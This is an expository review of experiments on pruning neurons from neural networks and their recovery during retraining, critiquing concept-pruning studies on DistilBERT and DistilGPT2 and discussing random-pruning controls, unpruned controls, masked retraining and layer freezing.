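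The GPT-2 results are slight evidence of an error in the concept experiment. In that model, the last layer's share of salient neurons rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, the highest of any layer, while the shares of the four layers before it fell. Lo and colleagues describe this result as a more even spread across the network, which is fair for most layers, but it does not show a move towards earlier layers.

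### Whether the pruned neurons stayed off

Lo and colleagues do not say whether they held the pruned weights at zero during retraining. They describe applying the pruning mask once, and their pseudocode has no step that maintains it afterwards. However, the caption of a diagram of DistilBERT after the person-name experiment describes the pruned neurons as inactive, which suggests they stayed off in that model.

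The layer results suggest otherwise for DistilGPT2. Pruning removed very few neurons from its embedding layer, leaving about 740. A silent neuron has the same mean activation on every kind of word, so it scores zero in the ranking. If the 2,688 pruned neurons had stayed silent, nearly all the surviving embedding neurons would have outranked them and entered the top half, but only about one did. Converting the shares to counts implies that at least 665 of the neurons salient before pruning were salient again after retraining. This minimum is the same even if the columns are in the wrong order. The same calculation for GPT-2 gives at least 515.

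The pruned weights may have grown back during retraining. Alternatively, some of the "removed" neurons may never have been inactive. Each layer of a GPT-2 model adds its result to the output of the layer before, so a position can stay active even when one layer's weights for it are zero. This could also help explain why DistilGPT2 lost so little at first. Either way, the DistilGPT2 curve is weak evidence that other neurons took over.

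Lo and colleagues' wording is also inconsistent about which neurons are involved. Their conclusion describes the concept moving to "remaining neurons", but their abstract describes tracking it in "pruned neurons". Their pseudocode computes one of the two tracking measures only for pruned neurons.

### Primed neurons

That measure is concept similarity, which compares what a neuron responded to before pruning with what it responds to after retraining. Lo and colleagues found the five words that accounted for most of the variation in a neuron's activation at each stage. They converted the words to vectors with Word2Vec, a system that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways, and averaged each set of five. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two averages w and w′:

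similarity = (w · w′) / (|w| |w′|)

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Lo and colleagues treated any value above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

In DistilBERT, neurons with high saliency for locations after retraining also tended to have high similarity. Lo and colleagues base their idea of "primed" neurons on this correlation. In DistilGPT2, most neurons scored above 0.5 on similarity regardless of their saliency, so similarity did not distinguish the neurons that came to represent locations.

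They are cautious about the link because the data vary widely. Most of the DistilBERT neurons score above 0.5 on both saliency and similarity, but they are widely spread within that cluster (standard deviations of 0.205 for saliency and 0.199 for similarity).

A neuron that hardly changes will also have high similarity, since the measure compares it with its own past. If such a neuron ranks high for locations after retraining, it may have responded to them all along but ranked too low to be pruned. That would mean the network already represented the concept in more than one place, so a special readiness to learn it would not be needed to explain the result.

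Lo and colleagues' main example is neuron 4148, in layer 5 of DistilBERT. The five words that affected it most at three stages were:

| Stage | Words |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1970, Bronze, Administrative, Thoroughbred, Egyptian |
| After 2 epochs | Palestinian, Maltese, Egyptian, Venezuelan, Damascus |
| After 8 epochs | Maltese, Malaysian, Bronze, Egyptian, Nordic |

They think the neuron learned locations while keeping part of its old role, making it polysemantic (responsive to several concepts). The return of "Bronze" fits that interpretation. But most of the new words are adjectives of nationality or region, which CoNLL-2003 labels as miscellaneous names. The list contains only one location name after two epochs, "Damascus", and none after eight. The neuron seems to have specialised in these adjectives, which are closely related to locations, and it already responded to one of them,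 "Egyptian".

The neurons most salient for locations after two epochs of retraining fit the idea of priming less well. Neuron 4983 went from responding to surnames such as "Wilcox", "Navarro" and "Peterson" to responding to "Congo", "Delhi" and "Hague", which are also names. Neuron 4976 changed much more, from "Workers" and "Regeneration" to "Buckinghamshire", "Manitoba" and "Middlesex". Judging by their index numbers, four of the five neurons listed are in the last layer and the other is in layer 5, so the strongest responses to locations had not moved to the middle of the network.

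The person-name experiment also fits the theory poorly. After eight epochs, mean similarity in DistilBERT was 0.925 in the embedding layer but only 0.107 in layer 5 and 0.043 in layer 6, the two layers where person names were most salient. So the neurons in those layers had, on average, little in common with what they were before. Each layer could still contain a primed minority of neurons, and the correlation Lo and colleagues report is between individual neurons.

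In another experiment, Lo and colleagues pruned half of DistilBERT's neurons, chosen by their response to three narrower concepts (origins in the United States, Mexico and Canada), and tracked the broader concept of North America. After retraining, mean saliency in most layers was between 0.45 and 0.65. They acknowledge that the recovery was not significant. Since saliency averages about 0.5 over all neurons, almost any concept could produce similar values.

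### Replications and related experiments

The evidence for DistilBERT's recovery is solid. In three runs with little variation, the network lost half of its layer-output neurons and nearly all of its ability to label names, then came within 0.01 of its original F1 after eight epochs on the full labelled dataset. Its score just after pruning was therefore a very poor predictor of its score after retraining. Someone with enough labelled examples could likewise undo an attempt to delete a concept by pruning, whether the surviving neurons took over, the pruned ones revived or the examples taught the concept again. Because any of these could explain the recovery, we can infer little from it about how much the original network depended on its location neurons. The evidence for relocation to middle layers and for primed neurons is much weaker than the evidence for the recovery.

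No replication on a larger language model appears to have been published as of October 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, starts from the pruning results but damages the model by fine-tuning it on corrupted data instead. In one experiment in the 2025 version, the model had to complete a sentence about a span of years with an end year later than the start year. After three epochs of retraining on clean data, an attention head that had dropped out of the model's mechanism for the task was part of it again, and a feed-forward layer had regained its original function. The model thus rebuilt much the same mechanism in the same components, whereas Lo and colleagues describe a concept moving to new ones. However, the fine-tuning had not removed those components, so the model did not need substitutes.

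Experimenters have also retrained image generators after removing a concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six ways of erasing Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ConceptPrune, which prunes neurons. The experimenters froze each erased model and trained a small set of added weights on Van Gogh-style pictures that the original model had generated. After 100 training steps with one picture each, a detector failed to find the style in only 1.5% to 18.5% of the pictures from ConceptPrune and three of the other methods. For the paper's own method, this share fell from 99% to 0%. Only the sixth method still erased the style from most pictures, with a fall from 92% to 72.5%.

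Because the weights were frozen, the pruned neurons could not grow back, as they may have in Lo and colleagues' models. However, the training pictures showed the style directly, so the new weights may have learned it from them instead of recovering knowledge that remained in the model after erasure.

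## Comparison runs: random pruning and extra training without pruning

Comparison runs change one part of the experiment and keep the rest the same. They test whether the choice of neurons to remove mattered and whether the extra training would have raised the score even without pruning, which a single recovery curve cannot show.

In a random-pruning control, the experimenter removes the same number of randomly chosen neurons and retrains the network in the same way. If this network recovers as well, the recovery does not depend on anything special about the concept neurons. In an unpruned control, the intact network gets the same extra training, which shows how much of the final score comes from training alone. The experimenter can also give the pruned network new random weights before training it. If it does as well, a network with no knowledge from before pruning could have learned the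 task from the retraining data. None of these runs shows whether retraining re-created the removed neurons.

### Random pruning in image classifiers

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) argued in *Recovering from Random Pruning* that pruned networks recover because the remaining parts adapt, whatever criterion is used to choose what to remove. Engineers had credited recovery to the criterion, assuming that a good one picks out parts the network does not need.

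Their main experiment used VGG-16, an image classifier, and ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They removed filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across an image to detect a pattern. They worked backwards from the last convolutional layer, removing a fixed share of each layer's filters and retraining the network for one epoch before moving to the next layer. They then retrained the whole network for 12 more epochs on a random tenth of the training images. Six runs chose the filters by a criterion, such as the total size of a filter's weights, and a seventh chose them at random. The intact network's accuracy was 69%. The table gives the accuracy after retraining for random choice and three of the criteria.

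| Filters kept | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| Largest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
| Highest mean activation | 65.2% | 57.0% | 40.9% |
| Strongest estimated effect on error | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

Only the weight-size criterion beat random choice at every level, by about two percentage points. With half the filters removed and all the training images used for retraining, the seven strategies finished between 66.3% and 67.6%, and random choice reached 67.0%. In ResNet-50, a deeper classifier, random choice did slightly better than the weight-size criterion in all six comparisons.

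The strategies also recovered at similar speeds. Nearly all of them, including random choice, reached their best score after about two epochs on a tenth of the data. More data raised the best score, but randomly pruned networks still recovered no more slowly than those pruned by weight size. These two epochs cover only the final stage of recovery, because the network had already trained for an epoch after losing filters from each layer.

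In another test, closer to a concept experiment, Mittal and colleagues pruned the 1,000-class VGG-16 and retrained it only on images from 52 ImageNet classes. One pruning method estimated how much each filter affected the error on these images and kept the filters with the largest effects. With 25%, 50% and 75% of the filters removed, networks pruned this way reached 85.7%, 79.5% and 65.5% on the 52 classes after retraining. Randomly pruned networks reached 85.9%, 82.0% and 69.2%. Keeping the filters that seemed to matter most for these classes was no better than keeping random ones, and was worse under heavy pruning.

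If a network recovers equally well whichever neurons it loses, its recovery measures spare capacity, meaning how much it can lose and still relearn the task from the available data. The recovery curve then doesn't reveal the role of the chosen neurons. They may still have mattered before pruning, and the initial drop in performance can show this. But evidence that they are unusually easy or hard to replace requires a difference between their recovery curve and the one for randomly pruned neurons.

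The result does not transfer directly to concept neurons, because all of these criteria remove the filters that look least important, while a concept experiment removes those that look most important. Mittal and colleagues showed that a network recovers about as easily from losing random filters as from losing supposedly dispensable ones. They did not remove the top-ranked filters, which might be harder to replace.

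### Later confirmations and limits

Later research has supported the broader claim that the pruning criterion matters little once the network has been retrained. Li, Adamczewski and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, compared six criteria in image classifiers and found that none was clearly best. The number of retraining epochs strongly influenced the final score, so they recommend standardising it.

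Li and colleagues use "random pruning" differently from Mittal. They drew the share of filters to remove from each layer at random, then used a criterion to choose the filters within the layer. Mittal's control fixed each layer's share and chose the filters at random. A third version ignores layers and draws filters at random from the whole network. Only Mittal's control and this third version test whether it matters which filters are removed, and Li and colleagues ran neither.

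Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) found in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* that the gaps between simple and sophisticated pruning criteria shrink as language models grow, up to 72 billion weights. They removed individual weights without regard to concepts, then adjusted the surviving weights, a small part of the model at a time, until each part's output resembled that of the original. In a Llama 3 model with half its weights removed, this repair reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) from 9.14 to 7.68. But it would make a poor test of dependence on concept neurons, because it trains the pruned model to match the original's activations, which could carry the deleted concept back in.

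Random pruning also stops matching careful pruning when too little of the network is left. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, removed 95.6% of the individual weights in two networks that sort images into ten classes. After retraining, both carefully pruned networks were within 0.3 percentage points of their original error rates, while both randomly pruned networks had 90% error, which is no better than guessing. Two sets of neurons can therefore look equally replaceable under light pruning but very different under heavy pruning, and an experiment that compares them at only one level could miss this.

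Different removals can produce similar curves, perhaps partly because much of what the model regains in retraining is general ability. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, pruned attention heads and feed-forward units from Llama models trained to follow instructions. In the 8B model, removing 30% lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 0.74 to 0.41, while knowledge and reasoning declined more slowly. Retraining on general instructions raised average performance by 0.010, compared with 0.005 for retraining on school mathematics problems, and was slightly better even on mathematics.

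Salim and colleagues conclude that much of the loss probably occurred because the model failed to respond coherently, though it still had the knowledge. The gains were small and they ran each training only once, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If they are right, a concept score could recover because the model has relearned how to answer, as it would have to after losing almost any large set of neurons.

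Starting again from random weights tests whether anything useful survived the pruning, but the results conflict. In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with half the usual number of filters from scratch. It reached 61.9%, well below the 67% or so of a full network retrained after losing half its filters. By contrast, Renda and colleagues recount a 2019 finding that, for many pruning methods, training the pruned network from scratch for as many epochs did as well as fine-tuning it, or better. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods, which adjust the weights and the pruning mask together, beat training from scratch.

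These comparisons use final accuracy, which is the wrong measure for detecting residual knowledge because, with enough data and time, a network trained from scratch can catch up with one that kept much of what it had learned. A large gap between the two after the first few hundred updates would be better evidence that the surviving weights held something useful, though that could be general skill at the task rather than knowledge of the concept.

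### Matching by number and matching by damage

A random control usually removes as many neurons as the concept run did, but the two networks may then start retraining from very different scores. In the DistilGPT2 experiment, random pruning did over four times as much damage as concept pruning. The alternative is a damage-matched random set, which causes about the same initial drop as removing the concept neurons. Pinier and colleagues used such sets for attention heads. Matching by neuron count and matching by damage can support opposite conclusions.

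In an invented example, a network marks place names with an F1 of 0.90. An experimenter removes 100 place-name neurons in one run, 100 random neurons in another, and 600 random neurons in a third, then retrains each network for one epoch.

| Neurons removed | F1 after pruning | F1 after one epoch | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 place-name neurons | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 random neurons | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
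| 600 random neurons | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

The place-name neurons look harder to replace than an equal number of random neurons, because the network that lost them ends with a lower score and a smaller normalised recovery. But they look easier to replace when compared with a set of random neurons whose removal does the same damage. From the same starting score, the network that lost the place-name neurons regained 0.45 in one epoch, while the network that lost 600 random neurons regained only 0.25.

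Both comparisons are correct, but each leaves a difference uncontrolled. Matching by number removes equally many neurons from each network, but a network whose score has fallen further has more to regain. Matching by damage equalises the starting score, but the third network has lost six times as many neurons and has less capacity left for relearning. Its slow recovery may be due to that reduced capacity, which would make it weak evidence about the place-name neurons. If an experimenter reports only one control, the choice of control partly determines the conclusion. Running both, with several random draws of each size, would show whether the conclusion depends on the matching.

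Two networks that pruning initially damages equally may not be equally hard to repair. Laurent and colleagues pruned three small image classifiers many times with different settings. For each run, they recorded how much the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changed immediately after pruning, and how much worse the network classified new images after full retraining. The rank correlation between these two measures, which would be 1 if both put the runs in the same order, was 0.67 for the simplest network but only 0.27 and 0.20 for the others. In those two networks, the difference in loss between two pruning criteria disappeared after one epoch.

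Damage matching therefore matters most for interpreting the early part of a retraining curve, because after long retraining the initial drop may have little to do with the final score. The runs used very heavy pruning of individual weights, so the correlations might differ when pruning a modest number of concept neurons.

How the removed units are distributed across layers may also matter less after retraining than before. In their longer paper, Mittal and colleagues removed about 1,600 filters from VGG-16 at random in two ways. One removed half the filters in every layer, and the other spared the small early layers and removed more from the large later ones. After retraining, accuracy was 67.0% and 67.6%, respectively. This is one comparison in one network, and matching the number of units removed from each layer is easy, so a careful control would still do it.

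### The unpruned control

Measuring how much of the improvement comes from extra training requires an unpruned network trained with the same additional data, number of updates and learning rates. A random-pruning control cannot isolate this effect, because both pruned networks receive the extra training.

The need for an unpruned control is clearest when a pruned model finishes above its original score, as DistilGPT2 did. The original score was evidently not the best the model could reach, so returning to it is not full recovery. Suppose a network scores 0.80, falls to 0.60 after pruning and reaches 0.84 after retraining. Its normalised recovery is 0.24 / 0.20, or 1.2, so it seems to have more than made up the loss. But if the intact network reaches 0.88 with the same training, the pruned one is still 0.04 behind. When the control's 0.88 replaces the original score in the calculation, recovery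 is 0.24 / 0.28, or about 0.86.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, ran the extra-training control on image classifiers. Their pruning method removes the smallest weights in several rounds and repeats the original learning-rate schedule after each one. For the control, they trained intact networks for the same number of steps with the same repeated schedule. On the standard datasets, the intact networks matched or beat the best pruned ones, so the longer training could explain why pruning had seemed to improve the networks.

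The outcome changed when Jin and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training images. The intact networks then did worse than the pruned ones on 9 of 13 benchmarks. For VGG-16, the difference ranged from 3.6 to 34.2 percentage points, depending on how many labels were wrong. They explain that a network with fewer weights fits the wrong labels less closely. A pruned model can therefore beat its original score for reasons other than extra training, and the control run without pruning is needed to measure how much each contributes.

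Mittal and colleagues' class-specific test lacks an unpruned control, because they report no result for the intact 1,000-class network after retraining on the 52 chosen classes. The intact network scored 74% on those classes, while the network that lost a quarter of its filters at random scored 85.9% after retraining on them. A network trained only on the 52 classes reached 87%. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the intact network was overloaded with information about the other 948 classes. It may just have been giving some images one of those 948 labels, a mistake that retraining on 52 classes would discourage with or without pruning.

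### Relearning that looks like recovery

Even a good control may leave it unclear whether a system recovered old knowledge or learned it again. A model of memory in the 2026 version of Xin Li's *What should we forget?* makes the distinction clear because the deleted content is known to be gone. The model is a store of entries that link cues to outcomes, and it keeps rewriting them from recent experience. It has no concept neurons. Li deleted a third of the entries and compared the damaged store with an undamaged one that received the same experience afterwards.

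The deletion lowered accuracy on the affected cues from 0.947 to 0.502, which is chance level. When the same material kept recurring, accuracy rose to 0.939, a normalised recovery of 0.98, and the damaged store became indistinguishable from the undamaged one. The recovery came entirely from new experience, not from residual knowledge of the deleted entries. Someone who did not know how the store worked could not have learned this from the recovery curve or from the comparison with the undamaged store.

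Recovery declined smoothly as the deleted material became rarer. When the material never recurred, accuracy on it stayed at chance, while the undamaged store still scored 0.947. Lo and colleagues retrained their models on the full labelled dataset, so the deleted material recurred in every epoch.

In a third condition, the cues gradually changed after the deletion. The damaged store soon handled the current cues well, with an accuracy of 0.912 after moderate change. An experimenter who tested only those cues would calculate a normalised recovery of 0.92, but accuracy on the original cues was only 0.732, a normalised recovery of 0.52. After larger changes, accuracy was 0.806 on the current cues and 0.519 on the original ones, so the store had learned much of the new material but retained almost nothing of the old.

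The undamaged store's accuracy on the original cues fell by the same amount, so the changing cues caused the lasting loss, not the deletion. Without the undamaged store for comparison, an experimenter who tested the original cues would have blamed the deletion, and one who tested only the current cues would have reported that memories had recovered when neither store still held them.

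## Restricting what retraining may change

Limiting which weights retraining may change can show whether the removed neurons themselves came back. Holding the removed weights at zero tests whether the rest of the network can recover without them. Freezing whole layers shows where in the network recovery can take place.

### How a removed neuron returns

Whether a removed neuron can grow back in ordinary training depends on which of its weights the experimenter zeroed.

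Take a single hidden neuron. It multiplies its inputs x by its input weights u, adds a constant b (its bias), and applies an activation function φ to get its activation h:

h = φ(u · x + b)

It then adds v h to the inputs of the next layer, where v lists its output weights. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient, the rate at which the loss L changes as that weight changes. A weight with a gradient of zero stays where it is. If δ is the gradient of L with respect to the next layer's inputs, the chain rule gives:

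∂L/∂v = δ h

∂L/∂u = (v · δ) φ′(u · x + b) x

∂L/∂b = (v · δ) φ′(u · x + b)

*GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same gradients for a different purpose, which is to add new neurons to a network during training. Each new neuron starts with some of its weights at zero, as a pruned neuron does.

The table shows what the gradients become in three cases, for an activation function with φ(0) = 0.

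| Set to zero | Gradient of v | Gradient of u | First update |
|---|---|---|---|
| v only | δ h | 0 | v grows back |
| u and b only | 0 | (v · δ) φ′(0) x | u grows back if φ′(0) is not zero |
| u, b and v | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes |

If only v is zero, the neuron still responds to the concept as before, but nothing later in the network receives its output. Suppose its activation on a place name is 3, δ for one of its output connections is −0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. One update moves that output weight from 0 to 0.15, which reconnects the old place-name detector. The gradient is zero on words that don't activate the neuron, so the place names cause the regrowth. Such a fast recovery shows only that pruning disconnected the detector without deleting it.

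If u and b are zero and v is intact, the detector is gone. The neuron can learn to detect something again only if its activation function has a nonzero slope at zero. Its old output weights then influence what it learns to detect, because v appears in the gradient of u. The slope at zero is 1 for tanh and 0.5 for GELU, which BERT uses in its hidden layers. For ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the slope at exactly zero is a convention, and any value from 0 to 1 is mathematically defensible. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, note that the main software libraries all use 0. A zeroed ReLU neuron therefore gets no gradient and stays off. Evci and colleagues had to change the convention to 1 to make their new neurons grow.

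If the experimenter zeroes a ReLU neuron's incoming weights u but leaves a positive bias b, the neuron outputs the constant b and its slope is 1, so both u and the outgoing weights v receive gradients.

If u, b and v are all zero and the activation function has φ(0) = 0, every gradient contains a factor of zero, so plain gradient descent can never revive the neuron. With an activation function where φ(0) ≠ 0, such as the sigmoid, the neuron can recover. A sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its input is zero, so v starts to grow at once.

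One pruning method depends on such regrowth. In *Soft Filter Pruning for Accelerating Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, He, Kang and colleagues (2018) zeroed the image filters with the smallest weights after every epoch, then trained the network for another epoch with those filters free to change. The filters became nonzero again. This was the aim, because fixing them at zero would have reduced the network's capacity to learn. Zeroed filters can recover in the ResNets they used, despite the ReLU activations, because a ResNet normally applies batch normalisation before the ReLU. This step rescales each filter's output and adds a learned offset, so the ReLU receives the offset instead of exactly zero. Evci and colleagues warn that batch normalisation can also greatly magnify the gradients of a unit whose inputs are all zero, so such a filter may return suddenly.

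### Holding removed weights at zero

Masked retraining rules out regrowth. The experimenter keeps the pruning mask (0 for removed weights, 1 for the rest) and applies it twice in each update:

1. Compute the gradients from the training data.
2. Multiply the gradients by the mask.
3. Let the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, update the weights.
4. Multiply the weights by the mask.

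Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) include the fourth step in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* because optimisers such as Adam can move a removed weight even when its gradient is zero. These optimisers keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and use it to update each weight. Suppose a weight's stored average is 0.02 when the experimenter sets the weight to zero, and each update keeps 90% of the stored value and adds the new gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves the weight to −0.0018, although its masked gradient is zero. Without the fourth step, the weight would eventually drift to about −0.018.

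PyTorch, a widely used library, does not prevent this. According to its documentation, its optimisers skip a step only when a gradient is missing, not when it is zero. A new optimiser with no stored averages would avoid the problem, provided the experimenter masks the gradients from the first update.

Chen and colleagues give weight decay as a second reason for the reset, but weight decay cannot move a removed weight by itself, because it shrinks each weight by a small fraction of its value at each update and a removed weight is already zero. The risk is that momentum from earlier updates will move it. Their procedure guarantees that removed weights are zero at the end of each epoch, but resetting them after every update is safer, because a weight that drifts during an epoch can affect the training of the others.

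Holding all of v at zero is enough to cut a whole neuron off from the next layer. This does not work for neurons defined as positions in a transformer layer's output, because such a position also carries the previous layer's output. The experimenter has to set the activation itself to zero every time the network runs, during both retraining and testing. Lo and colleagues pruned neurons of this kind but did not report whether they masked the weights.

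If a masked network recovers, the removed weights cannot be responsible, but masking does not decide between the other explanations of a fast recovery.

### Freezing weights by size

Chen and colleagues applied masked retraining to three image classifiers: the small, early LeNet-5 and the much larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They call each weight a "weight-level neuron" and chose weights by size alone, so their experiment involved no concept neurons. Zeroing a weight cuts only one of a neuron's connections, not all of them as removing the neuron would.

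They trained each network for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 (60,000 small images in 10 classes) or Mini-ImageNet (60,000 images in 100 classes). They then sorted all the weights, excluding biases, by absolute value and divided them into ten equal groups. In each run they zeroed and froze one group and retrained the remaining weights for 20 epochs.

The networks recovered after losing any of the nine lower groups of weights, and some ended above their original accuracy. They did not recover after losing the largest 10% of weights. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy, which is chance for ten classes, and stayed there. LeNet-5 also had a marked, lasting drop in accuracy but remained above chance.

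Chen and colleagues then divided the top 10% into finer bands. In the ResNets, the lasting damage came from losing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered almost fully from losing any other band.

The paper is unclear about how much accuracy drops. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues say that pruning the top 10% leaves accuracy 10–20% below its original level. But judging by the colour scales of their charts, the intact ResNets scored around 80% on CIFAR-10, so a fall to chance would be a drop of about 70 percentage points. The 10–20% figure may be for LeNet-5, though they do not say so.

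Their control is also hard to interpret. They repeated the experiment ten times with randomly chosen weights but give no accuracies for these runs. They describe the networks that lost their largest weights as stuck at "the random-ablation baseline". Taken literally, this would mean that removing random weights did just as much lasting damage as removing the largest ones. They probably meant the level of random guessing, since they then contrast LeNet-5 with that level. They report no measure of variation between runs.

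Two further experiments, without retraining, measured how much the intact networks relied on their largest weights. In the first, Chen and colleagues removed weights one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the top tenth by effect, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The researchers warn that the effect of a single weight in a large network is close to noise.

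In the second test, Chen and colleagues altered a whole group of weights at once. Dividing the largest tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 by a fixed amount lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 79.33, against 3.33 for a random tenth. Part of this difference arises because scaling changes large weights most. It is also unclear what unit these losses are in. The paper labels them as percentage points, but at least some must be relative losses, because it lists a loss of 72.36 for ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, where the colour scale implies an original accuracy of only about 40%.

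### A score that hides the size of the loss

To compare the ten groups after retraining, Chen and colleagues computed what they call irreplaceability:

R(i) = (r_max + ε − r_i) / (n (r_max + ε) − Σ r_j)

Here r_i is the accuracy after removing group i and retraining, r_max is the highest such accuracy, and the sum runs over all n groups. The constant ε is 0.000001 and only prevents division by zero. The numerator is how far r_i falls below r_max, and the denominator is the total of these shortfalls, so the scores add up to 1.

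Because the score is a share, it doesn't measure the size of the total drop in performance, and a trivial drop can score almost the same as a complete breakdown. Suppose that a network reaches 0.900 after losing any of nine groups and 0.899 after losing the tenth. The tenth group's score is 0.001001 / 0.001010, or 0.991. If the network had instead fallen to 0.100 after losing the tenth group, the score would be 0.800001 / 0.800010, or 0.99999.

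A group can also score low when the network depends on it heavily. If the network collapsed after losing any one of the ten groups, each group would score only 0.1, the same as if the network had recovered fully every time, because the formula doesn't include the intact network's accuracy.

One of Chen and colleagues' own results shows the problem. They trained LeNet-5 on charts of futures prices and repeated the procedure. After retraining, accuracy was 50.00% when the largest tenth of the weights had been removed and between 54.62% and 55.03% when any other tenth had. The loss of about five percentage points gave the largest tenth an irreplaceability of 56.75%, more than nine times that of any other tenth.

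These scores do not follow from the formula. Applied to the listed accuracies, the formula gives the largest weights a score of 77%. It gives the group with the highest accuracy a score of essentially zero, but Chen and colleagues list 3.73%. They also list the same score, 6.04%, for two groups with accuracies of 54.62% and 55.02%. Whatever the cause, the accuracies are more informative than the scores. Normalised recovery would be better than a share for comparing groups.

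### Too little network left

Masking permanently shrinks a network by fixing some of its weights at zero. The network may then fail to recover because too little of it is left to do the task, even if the removed neurons were quite ordinary. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) reports that short retraining can restore a network that loses filters from resilient layers, but that the network may not regain its original accuracy after heavy pruning or the loss of filters from sensitive layers.

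Chen and colleagues concede that this objection applies to their result. They accept that freezing the largest weights at zero removes much of the network's capacity, which may partly explain why the network did not recover.

The simplest form of the objection, that the networks lost too many weights to recover, does not fit the data. All ten groups contained the same number of weights, and the networks recovered from losing any of the other nine. Removing the band near the top 0.1% also did lasting damage, although it contained far fewer weights. The position of the lost weights might still explain the difference. Large weights may be concentrated in a few narrow layers, and a network that loses most of one layer can be badly damaged even if it keeps 99.9% of its weights.

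Recovery can also fail because of too little retraining. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a language model that was close to useless after losing half its weights, with a perplexity of 24,686.5 on one set of web text. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, it performed about as well as models pruned to the same size by other methods. A very bad score just after pruning is therefore poor evidence that a network has too little capacity left, and a shorter retraining run might have wrongly suggested that this model could not recover.

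However, 20 epochs is a reasonable amount of retraining for CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 that starts from random weights normally rises far above chance accuracy (10%) in its first few epochs, so one that stays at chance for 20 epochs probably has something blocking the signal.

Batch normalisation is a possible explanation, though Chen and colleagues do not discuss it. It multiplies each filter's output by a learned scale that usually starts at 1, far larger than a typical filter weight. ResNet-18 has 4,800 such scales, about 0.04% of its weights, and ResNet-50 has 26,560, about 0.11%. If Chen and colleagues included the scales in their ranking, most would have been near the top 0.1%. Zeroing and freezing all of them would make the network give every image the same output, however the other weights were retrained. LeNet-5 in its standard form has no batch normalisation, which would explain why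 it stayed above chance. But their formal definition of a weight covers only positions within filters, and if they left the scales out of the ranking, this explanation fails.

A network may fail to recover from losing its concept neurons because it has too little capacity left. One way to test this is to remove and mask the same number of random neurons from each layer in another copy of the network, then retrain it. If that copy recovers and the one without concept neurons does not, reduced size alone doesn't explain the failure.

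The other option is to keep the removed neurons masked and add an equal number of new ones to the same layers. Evci and colleagues' method, for example, sets the new neurons' input weights to zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's output at first. If the network recovers with the new neurons but not without them, it probably lacked capacity. If it still fails to recover, pruning more likely removed something that the retraining data or recipe cannot restore.

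The objection applies only to slow or failed recoveries. DistilBERT recovered after losing half of its layer-output neurons, so it evidently had enough capacity, whether or not some of those neurons grew back.

### Retraining only some layers

Experimenters can freeze whole layers, not just the parts they removed, and see whether retraining the rest restores performance. Mittal and colleagues did this with VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers that extract patterns from an image, followed by fully connected layers that use those patterns to choose a class. They pruned layer by layer, as in their random-pruning runs, but limited which layers retraining could change.

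| Layers retrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 67% |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.23% |
| The pruned layer and the layers next to it | 57.9% |
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |

Mittal and colleagues do not state how many filters they removed in these runs, but the 67% matches their result for half the filters.

Retraining only the fully connected layers, which contain about 90% of VGG-16's weights, restored barely any of the performance lost to pruning, while retraining only the convolutional layers, which contain about 10%, restored nearly all of it. The location of the trainable weights therefore mattered much more than their number. Mittal and colleagues think that the pruned convolutional layers, left unadjusted as more filters were removed, produced such poor descriptions of the images that no later layer could compensate.

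They explain the intermediate result as a cascade. When the layer after the pruned one adapts, its output changes, so the next layer has to adapt too, and so on through the network. Recovery can therefore involve layers far from the pruned one. This weakens claims about where a concept moved, because a layer may change during retraining only to adapt to changes in earlier layers.

*Demystifying Neural Network Filter Pruning* (2018) examines more directly what the surviving filters do. The researchers picked four unpruned filters from VGG-16 at random and visualized the patterns they responded to at several stages of retraining. The patterns changed gradually and substantially, which the researchers interpret as the filters taking on new functions to make up for the removed ones. Four filters judged by eye are weak evidence, but the finding fits Mittal and colleagues' result.

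Retraining very few of a language model's weights can be enough to repair it after pruning. *PERP* (2023) reports experiments on OPT-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, after its smallest individual weights were removed. Retraining only the output layer or only the embedding layer, which turns word pieces into activations, failed to restore performance. Retraining only the biases, 0.03% of the total, recovered most of the lost performance. So did retraining only the settings of the normalisation layers, which shift and rescale activations and make up 0.01% of the total, or roughly 270,000 numbers.

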